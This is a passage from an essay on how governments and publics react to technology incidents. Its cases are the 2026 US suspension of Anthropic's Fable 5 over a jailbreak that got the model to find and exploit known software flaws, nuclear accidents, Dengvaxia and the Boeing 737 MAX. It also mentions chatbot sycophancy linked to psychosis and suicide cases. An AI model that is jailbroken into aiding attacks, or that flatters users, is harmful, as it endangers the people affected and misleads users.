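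In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no facts to support this. One official gave another reason, saying the models had to stay restricted for perhaps several weeks while the government strengthened its own systems, according to an Axios report cited in RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Asked why only Anthropic's models were affected, an official said no other model on the market had reached the same level of capability.

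These reasons are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A developer can patch a jailbreak, screen customers to keep out foreign spies, or delay a release to give the government time. Neither Anthropic nor the public could tell from the letter which problem mattered most, so they could not tell what would count as solving it.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, publicly known software flaws that other available models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and had therefore combined several layers of protection with monitoring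 for misuse. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

Anthropic also disputed the government's account of events. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that it had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier sign that officials saw a national security threat. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release after helping to test it. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue and had cut off the foreign organisation, a telecoms company, without any threat of export controls. A spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had never raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak.

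Both sides agree that the jailbreak existed and that Amodei considered it minor. They disagree about how dangerous it was and whether he refused to act on it. Much of the evidence about whether he refused comes from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. The calls lasted for hours, and one side could have heard an ultimatum in what the other considered patient persuasion.

### How access returned

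Talks continued almost daily, and the government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed restricted. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

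Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In exchange, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of requiring a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The original order had no sunset clause to make it lapse unless renewed, so its end depended entirely on these negotiations.

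Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's review of the jailbreak, in which several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too. Government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in these findings, but it worked with the government and Amazon on the review, and outsiders can easily check its claims about other companies' public models.

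Anthropic also trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter blocks harmless coding requests more often, which slightly inconveniences users. The fix was targeted, and the government can fairly say that it came only after the order. It is impossible to know whether a milder threat would have led Anthropic to make it.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easy the technique is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure.

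### Objections to the order's legality and fairness

The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the power as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

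The rule that Lutnick invoked was also an awkward fit. It concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the choice odd. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Lawfare explains that export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Someone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Fable 5's customers never received the weights. They sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back, so the order extended a law about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

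Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The EFF, a digital rights group, helped establish that principle in the 1990s by challenging export controls on encryption software, and it regards limits on access to AI models as a similar restriction. The comparison is imperfect, because the encryption cases were about people publishing their own code, whereas Anthropic keeps its model's weights secret.

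Another complaint is about procedure. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and gave government agencies 30 days to examine them, according to the think tank CEPA. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June letter imposed, without published criteria, the compulsory approval that the executive order had disclaimed. The letter also applied only to Anthropic, which was already fighting the administration in court. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national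 security.

Under the blame model, officials would not have needed a grudge to act as they did. Anthropic had itself said that Mythos-level hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. If officials had ignored a warning from Amazon's chief executive and a major cyberattack had followed, they could not have defended their decision, while complaints from a company the administration disliked would have done them little harm. "Our hands were tied," a White House official told Axios. Officials would have faced the same incentives with or without a grudge, so their actual motive cannot be inferred from the model.

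Just Security points out that without broader safety rules for AI, one-off private orders may have been the Commerce Department's only option. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process, but no such law existed on June 12.

### Was fast action right?

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. The government can restore access to a model within days, but it cannot take back what an attacker has already learned or stolen. Officials also could not simply accept Anthropic's assurance that the problem was minor, since the company was preparing to sell shares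 to the public and had much to lose from a recall.

This argument is strongest if the order kept dangerous abilities out of reach. This effect is e in the bank example, the share of the harm that a measure prevents. If weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm from that technique, however likely or severe an attack might be. The order could still have been worthwhile, because on the evening of June 12 officials could not rule out that the technique, or a variation on it, could get Fable 5 to do much more than the researchers had demonstrated.

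This possible benefit came with some definite harms. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The order also deprived defenders of Mythos 5, although the problem Amazon had reported was with Fable 5's safeguards. The British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals and researchers in the country had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and French politicians called for European AI that no foreign government could switch off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. That would be a serious loss, since officials learned of this jailbreak only because a company told them.

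A short suspension of Fable 5 alone, while government researchers ran the same test on other public models, would have provided most of the protection with much less disruption. Anthropic said on the first night that it had already made that comparison, and officials had good reason to repeat it themselves. If they got the same result, the case for the order became much weaker, unless they had unpublished evidence of a wider danger.

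## Lasting public rejection of a technology

The official who issued the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrew it after 18 days. A public backlash may last for decades because nobody has the authority to end it. Nuclear power is the longest-running example, and economists have tried to measure the cost of rejecting it.

### Three Mile Island

American support for building more nuclear plants fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but partly recovered within a year. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential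 commission reported on the accident. By January 1980 it was back to 12 points.

The accident barely changed views on nuclear safety. In October 1978, 64 percent of respondents called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, and 67 percent did so in the week after the accident. Most people already opposed having a plant in their own community, by 56 to 35 percent, and that hardly changed either. Only 15 to 20 percent wanted every plant shut for good. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 23 percent supported shutting them all and 60 percent disagreed.

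Answers depended heavily on the question. Between 67 and 75 percent supported pausing reactor construction until safety questions were resolved, but only 21 to 26 percent opposed new licences if the government required better safety standards. Most people seem to have preferred making reactors safer to getting rid of them.

In three national polls, between half and three-quarters of respondents rejected the idea that the Three Mile Island accident was a freak event. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Rosa, 2001) follows opinion over a longer period and finds clear support before the accident, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. In March 1999, 60 percent of Americans still opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favour. Chernobyl seems to have turned ambivalence into opposition, although American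 plants did not use the Soviet design.

Even opposition to nuclear energy eventually faded. Gallup (2019) found Americans evenly split, with 49 percent in favour and 49 percent opposed. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, found 77 percent in favour and 23 percent opposed. Bisconti's figures include no undecided respondents, so the true swing is probably smaller than the two polls suggest.

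### Why utilities stopped building reactors

American utilities had reasons besides the Three Mile Island accident to stop building reactors. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) calculates that about 40 percent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed to about 3 percent after the oil shocks of the 1970s, leaving utilities with far more capacity than they needed. Interest rates then peaked at around 20 percent, making it ruinously expensive to finance projects that take years to earn anything.

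Construction costs were also rising steeply before the Three Mile Island accident. The Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* covers 48 American reactors begun in 1967 or later and finished before the accident. Costs rose by 190 percent over that period.

AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that reactors half-built at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figure excludes financing charges, so it largely reflects the work of redesigning and rebuilding to meet the new safety requirements that followed the accident. Costs rose much less in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

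*Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) studied nuclear reactor construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced them worldwide, but Three Mile Island did not.

### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel industry

Most of the slowdown in nuclear power's growth after Chernobyl took place in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 operating reactors in 1985. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compare the yearly growth in reactor numbers before and after 1986 in 34 countries. The average democracy went from adding about one reactor a year to immediately adding less than one every two years, and later none. The other countries slowed much less, and in the simplest comparison they did not slow at all.

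The three economists suspected that nuclear power's competitors had taken advantage of public fear, so they compared campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies with votes on nuclear bills in Congress. Before Chernobyl, members were no less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more of this money. After the accident, they were less likely to do so, and the change was concentrated in close votes. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles after the accident.

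Donations from fossil-fuel companies also rose, by an estimated 40.5 percent relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, although the statistical evidence for this rise is weak. The rise came from more companies starting to give, since those that already gave did not increase their donations. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, the estimated rise was 145.5 percent, and the evidence for it was stronger.

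In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some members of parliament, who can be compared with members sponsored by other unions. Miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985 against a government that saw nuclear power as a way to depend on them less. After Chernobyl, the mining-sponsored members gave many more anti-nuclear speeches, while members sponsored by other unions did not. A general concern for public safety is unlikely to explain the increase, because the mining-sponsored members did not start talking more about hospitals, health or clean water.

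This is good evidence that rivals used the accident, but weaker evidence that they caused the slowdown. Donors may have sought out politicians who were already changing their minds, and nobody knows how many reactors utilities would have built without the lobbying.

The slowdown also made nuclear power less safe, because countries that needed electricity and were not opening new plants kept old ones running past their planned retirement. Reactors in democracies became 3.75 years older on average compared with those elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues used past incidents to estimate how risk depends on a reactor's age and design generation. Based on those estimates, the predicted risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of its average level. This is a kind of substitute risk, with old reactors running in place of the new ones that people had rejected. But the prediction uses only age and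 generation, so it leaves out improvements in how people run old plants, such as the reforms American operators made after Three Mile Island.

### Testing the figure of 318 million life-years

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear power caused by Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, mostly because countries burned fossil fuels instead. Satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 show that the air in nearby cities gets cleaner after a nuclear plant opens, which they convert into about 816,000 life-years saved per plant. They multiply this by 389 missing reactors, based on their estimate that Chernobyl reduced growth by 0.301 reactors per country per year across 34 countries over 38 years.

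Makarin and colleagues call the work preliminary and warn against taking the figure literally. Its main problem is the assumption that countries would otherwise have kept adding reactors at the old pace until 2024. Construction starts had peaked at 44 in 1976, a decade before Chernobyl, according to NucNet's *Report points to steady decrease in nuclear reactors under construction*. Because reactors take years to build, the number in operation kept climbing into the mid-1980s even though fewer new projects were starting. Counting operating reactors therefore makes the break in 1986 look more sudden than it was.

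The problem is worst for the United States, where the study attributes 173 missing plants and 141 million lost life-years to Chernobyl, even though American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before the accident. The units also don't match, because the 389 are reactors while the health benefit is for a whole plant, and many plants have several reactors.

A rough recalculation shows how much these points matter:

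| Assumption, each added to the ones above | Missing plants | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own figures | 389 | 318 million |
| Leave out the United States | 216 | 176 million |
| Count two reactors per plant | 108 | 88 million |
| Blame Chernobyl for only half of the rest | 54 | 44 million |

The last two rows use invented round numbers, and leaving out the United States entirely goes too far if utilities there might have resumed ordering in the 1990s. Still, the loss could plausibly be a seventh of the published figure.

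Even 44 million life-years is far more than the Chernobyl accident itself took. A group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to its radiation. A 2006 report for Green members of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. If each of 60,000 people lost 40 years of life, the total would be 2.4 million life-years.

More reactors would also have meant more accidents, and Makarin and colleagues could not quantify that harm. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years and five had melted down, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. If 389 extra reactors had opened at an even pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years, which implies two or three more meltdowns at that rate. If each had been as deadly as the highest of these estimates for Chernobyl, about 6 million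 life-years would have been lost. This does not include lost land or financial costs, and the Chernobyl emergency response and clean-up alone cost about $68 billion.

The economist Alex Tabarrok reaches a similar view in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). He thinks the index used to convert pollution into life-years gives numbers on the high side, but he considers the conclusion almost certainly right.

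Nuclear construction continued elsewhere after the democracies retreated from it. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), builders started ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. Over the past decade, 94 percent of new reactors had a Chinese or Russian design.

### Germany after Fukushima

Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, and around 2000 a government that included the Green Party agreed to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest ones into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 people protested across the country. The government took eight older reactors offline and by May returned to a version of the original plan. The accident revived a policy that already had organised supporters, much as Birkland found with oil spills.

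In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate that closing the reactors cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They used hourly data from power plants to predict how each would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

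People still quote a higher figure, $12 billion a year, from the January 2020 working paper version of the study (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). That was about €10.6 billion at 2017 exchange rates, so the currency explains only part of the difference. The rest is due to the revision, which also replaced the single figure with a range.

The estimated cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* lists the working paper's main inputs as 1,100 extra deaths a year at $7.9 million each, or $8.7 billion, and 36 million tons of carbon dioxide at $50 a ton, or $1.8 billion. Some economists might halve the value of a life because air pollution mostly kills old people, and that would reduce the total to less than $8 billion.

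The closures also reduced the risk of an accident. At one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, the ten reactors closed by 2017 would together have had about a 1 in 300 chance of a meltdown each year. Avoiding that risk would be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if a meltdown cost between €0.9 trillion and €2.4 trillion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, at about $190 billion. The closures also avoided some nuclear waste, but that benefit is far too small to make up the difference.

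Defenders of the phase-out can object that the estimate takes Germany's growth in wind and solar power as given. If closing reactors helped create the political will for renewables, the estimate leaves out a benefit of the policy. Closing coal plants first would have led to fewer deaths, but in a 2015 survey 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. People who die from air pollution are hard to identify and do not appear on the news, so voters had little reason to connect those deaths with the policy.

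### The dengue vaccine scare in the Philippines

Hostility to one product can also spread to unrelated ones. Dengvaxia, made by the French company Sanofi, was the first licensed vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne viral disease. The Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren in April 2016, and more than 800,000 received it. On November 29, 2017, Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had never had the disease before vaccination. The health department suspended the programme within days.

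The risk was real but limited. Saranya Sridhar and colleagues (2018) reanalysed Sanofi's dengue vaccine trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among children aged 9 to 16 who had already had dengue, 0.38 percent of those vaccinated were hospitalised with it over five years, compared with 1.88 percent of the unvaccinated. Among children who had never had dengue, the figures were 1.57 percent with the vaccine and 1.09 percent without. The second difference could be due to chance in this age group, but the evidence of harm was much stronger when younger children were included.

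For every 1,000 children vaccinated, there are 15 fewer hospital cases among those who have already had dengue and about 5 more among those who have not. The vaccine therefore prevents more cases than it causes as long as at least a quarter of children have already had dengue. Most children in the Philippines had. If 85 percent had, vaccinating 800,000 children would prevent about 10,200 hospital cases and cause about 580.

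Those averages did not reassure parents whose child was in the second group and would have been safer without the vaccine. Suspending the programme was a reasonable first step. In 2018 the World Health Organization recommended a targeted fix, which was to test children's blood first and vaccinate only those who had already had dengue.

By then the dispute in the Philippines had spread beyond the dengue vaccine. The Public Attorney's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, carried out autopsies and blamed the vaccine for children's deaths, over the objections of many doctors. Heidi Larson and colleagues (2019) compared surveys of 1,500 Filipinos in 2015 and 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93 to 32 percent, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82 to 21 percent. These falls include people who moved from strong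 to mild agreement, so they do not mean that most people had turned against vaccines. But the questions were about vaccines in general, and nothing had happened to cast doubt on vaccines other than the one for dengue.

In February 2019 the health department declared a measles outbreak. More than 40,000 people caught the disease that year and more than 500 died. The Dengvaxia scare probably contributed, but measles vaccination had been falling for years, from above 80 percent of children in 2008 to below 70 percent in 2017. Measles also surged in many other countries in 2019, the worst year worldwide since the 1990s. Two surveys three years apart are not enough to separate the scare's effect from those trends, so nobody can say how many of the deaths the scare caused.

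### How unpopular AI is

Americans were already pessimistic about AI before the incidents of summer 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. Seventeen percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42 percent expected a negative one. Sixty-five percent of all respondents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among people who expected a very positive effect, 43 percent wanted more regulation.

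Their hostility to AI varied by issue. Fifty-seven percent expected AI to help medical research, but only 17 percent expected it to improve mental health and 14 percent expected a good effect on household utility costs. Among people with jobs, 41 percent worried that they would lose work or hours because of AI.

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, are an obvious target. In the same survey, 49 percent opposed new ones in their area and 21 percent supported them. Opponents led by 28 points, compared with 21 points when Americans were asked about a local nuclear plant in October 1978, though far more people are neutral now.

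Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest American school districts were banning students from using generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The evidence on learning is too limited to show whether the bans are an overreaction. A Stanford review, also covered by Education Week, found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. A blanket ban stops students from having AI do their work, but also from using it for explanations or practice. Students generally learned more from the latter, but neither use helped consistently.

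In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. In Texas, a candidate who had promised to freeze data-centre construction won the governorship, according to Fortune. But most of these results were probably not a vote on AI. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well.

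### Incidents, jobs or electricity bills?

Very little of this hostility can have come from the order against Anthropic or the Hugging Face breach, because most of it predates them. The Annenberg survey ended in March, and most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the breach. Candidates who carefully test their messages chose to talk about jobs, bills and children, which suggests these issues moved voters more than runaway software did.

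Concern about children and chatbots is partly a response to incidents, though these unfold more slowly and privately than the hacking of a company. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had talked to ChatGPT about killing himself. The OECD defines a death to which an AI system contributes as a serious incident. A parent who supports a school ban after reading about such a case may say they are worried about childhood, and a pollster will probably record it that way.

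Unlike an accident, a higher electricity bill can result from a data centre working as intended. A technical fix after a security breach will not win over a family that objects to the bill. A government that treats all hostility to AI as fear of accidents may therefore fix the cause of an accident and still face hostility over bills.

A pollster would have to ask similar groups of people the same questions before and after the summer's incidents to measure their effect. Comparing polls with different wording would not work, as the 40-point swings after Three Mile Island show.

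### What rules people prefer

People can dislike AI without wanting to ban it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study which kinds of regulation people prefer. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. They randomly varied whether each proposal gave priority to safety or innovation, put the government or technology companies in charge, and operated nationally or internationally, to measure how much each feature affected people's choices. They ran the experiment in December 2025, before the main incidents of 2026, and published it in July 2026.

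Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over company control, or for international over national rules. The gap was similar for AI at work, in policing and in war.

The countries differed more on who should make the rules:

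| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| India | Safety, by a modest margin | No clear preference | International |
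| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, leaned more strongly towards safety. Left-right ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where preferences have also shifted with perceived risks and dramatic events. If the comparison holds, a serious AI accident could quickly strengthen demand for safety rules on both the left and the right.

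The experiment is a limited guide to policy because participants didn't have to spend money or give up a product they used to get the safety they chose. People may answer differently when a safety rule takes away a tool they use at work. None of the proposals was a ban, so the results don't measure how many people would have wanted one. Still, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, which suggests that people wanted some regulation and were flexible about its form. Similarly, most Americans after Three Mile Island were willing to accept new reactors under better safety standards.

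### How AI differs from nuclear power

Complete rejection should be less likely for AI than it was for nuclear power, because people use AI themselves. In the Annenberg survey, 67 percent had used it at least a few times in the past month, and banning chatbots would take away something people already use. Voters who rejected nuclear power lost nothing they could see, since electricity from coal worked just as well in their homes. But using AI doesn't necessarily make people like it. Only 17 percent were optimistic, and people can use AI to write a letter while disliking what it does to the job market.

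Personal use also gives people their own evidence. After Three Mile Island, ordinary Americans had to rely on experts and journalists to judge whether reactors were safe. A person who uses a chatbot every day can see when it makes mistakes. But that experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. A thousand good answers about recipes are almost no evidence of whether a model can break into a power company, so familiarity could make people too relaxed about the most serious risks.

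AI software is much harder to keep out than a nuclear reactor. A town or country can refuse to host nuclear plants, but people who lose access to an AI service can often switch to a foreign one or run a freely available model on their own computers, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Schools have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a classroom ban doesn't stop students from using AI on their phones at home.

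Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear power. They occupy fixed sites, take years to plan, and need permission from local officials who answer to voters. Opponents who cannot stop a model's release can still block the data centre it would have run in. Blocking data centres would slow both safe and dangerous uses of AI. It could also keep older computers in service longer, though they do not become dangerous with age as reactors can.

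## Weak responses and fading attention

People often lose interest in an accident within weeks or months, sometimes before anyone has dealt with the cause. Hostility that lasts for decades, as it did with nuclear power, is unusual.

### Why a serious event can change little

Suppose the bank blames the company that made its agent, and the company blames the bank for leaving a password in the test system. The regulator then has a defensible reason to wait for an investigation, and by the time it is finished, the press has stopped covering the story.

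A quick patch can have the same effect. If the bank changes its password and announces that it has solved the problem, that is true for the bank, but other banks are as exposed as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), two AI researchers who want to halt frontier AI development, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI companies are especially prone to patching. They note that after a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause and changed their methods. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases of psychosis and suicide. The contrast with NASA holds for faults inside a model, which nobody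 can yet fully explain. It is weaker for the bank's failure, because investigators can trace a forgotten password as easily as NASA's engineers could trace an electrical fault.

Officials also depend on companies for much of what they know. The bank and its supplier hold the agent's activity logs, and outsiders see only what those companies choose to disclose or are legally required to. Even officials who have the facts may hold back, for fear that a country that restricts its own banks' agents could lose business to countries that do not.

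Inaction can also be safe for officials. In *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, Maor writes that it is much harder to blame decision makers for doing nothing than for doing something. Officials may still fear being blamed for waiting, as the regulator did in the blame model, but people can only blame them for ignoring a warning if they know there was one. A warning in a junior engineer's memo creates much less pressure than the one Amazon's chief executive personally gave the Treasury secretary in June 2026.

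### The issue-attention cycle

Public pressure also tends to fade on its own. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle, and Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided it into five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". Often after some dramatic events, people become aware of the problem and feel confident that society can solve it quickly.
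3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. It would take a lot of money, and also sacrifices from large groups who benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. But the offices and programmes that governments set up earlier almost always survive, and they often have some effect.

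Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting in itself. The failure at the bank meets all three conditions. Few people had their accounts frozen, many more benefit from AI, and the story stops being interesting once the accounts work again.

Downs thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. AI may differ, because developers keep releasing more capable models, so the danger can grow while attention fades.

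Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Some of that increase may reflect the growth of the federal government, but the result still supports Downs's point that institutions outlast the excitement that created them. This is a reason to set up a permanent body while people are still paying attention.

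### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of Boeing's most popular airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a near miss on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta in October 2018. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the crew struggled to keep the nose up. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them which switches would cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The crew landed safely, but the captain's log entry left out how they had regained control.

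The next day, October 29, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

About a week later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots what to do if the tail moved on its own but did not mention MCAS. According to a later head of the agency, the FAA had already concluded that Boeing would have to redesign the software. In late November a Boeing official told pilots from American Airlines that the fix might take about six weeks.

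On December 3, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, more than 15 fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people during the fleet's 30-year lifetime, even with the directive in force. They expected a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on it.

The estimate assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depended on this assumption. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If an average of 375 aircraft flew during the seven months before the fix, they accumulated about 220 aircraft-years.

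| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's lifetime | Chance of a crash before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 20% |
| 1 in 4 | 375 | 43% |

Waiting seven months looked like a small risk under the FAA's assumption, but Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS misfired, although the FAA's guidance was to expect a reaction within four. The pilot called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

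In February 2019, the FAA's top safety official, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". On March 10, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

By March 12, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and other countries had grounded the 737 MAX. That evening the FAA said it still had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day, and it stayed out of service for 20 months.

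### Delegated certification and the 2020 law

Boeing's own employees helped certify the 737 MAX. The FAA delegates some of its authority to manufacturers' staff, which saves it from hiring an expert on every component. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) reports that Congress encouraged this delegation and, in a 2018 law, directed the FAA to make full use of it.

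The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA's weak oversight, which they attributed to regulatory capture. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes their finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The FAA and Boeing maintained that the certification had followed the rules, which, if true, is a reason to change the rules.

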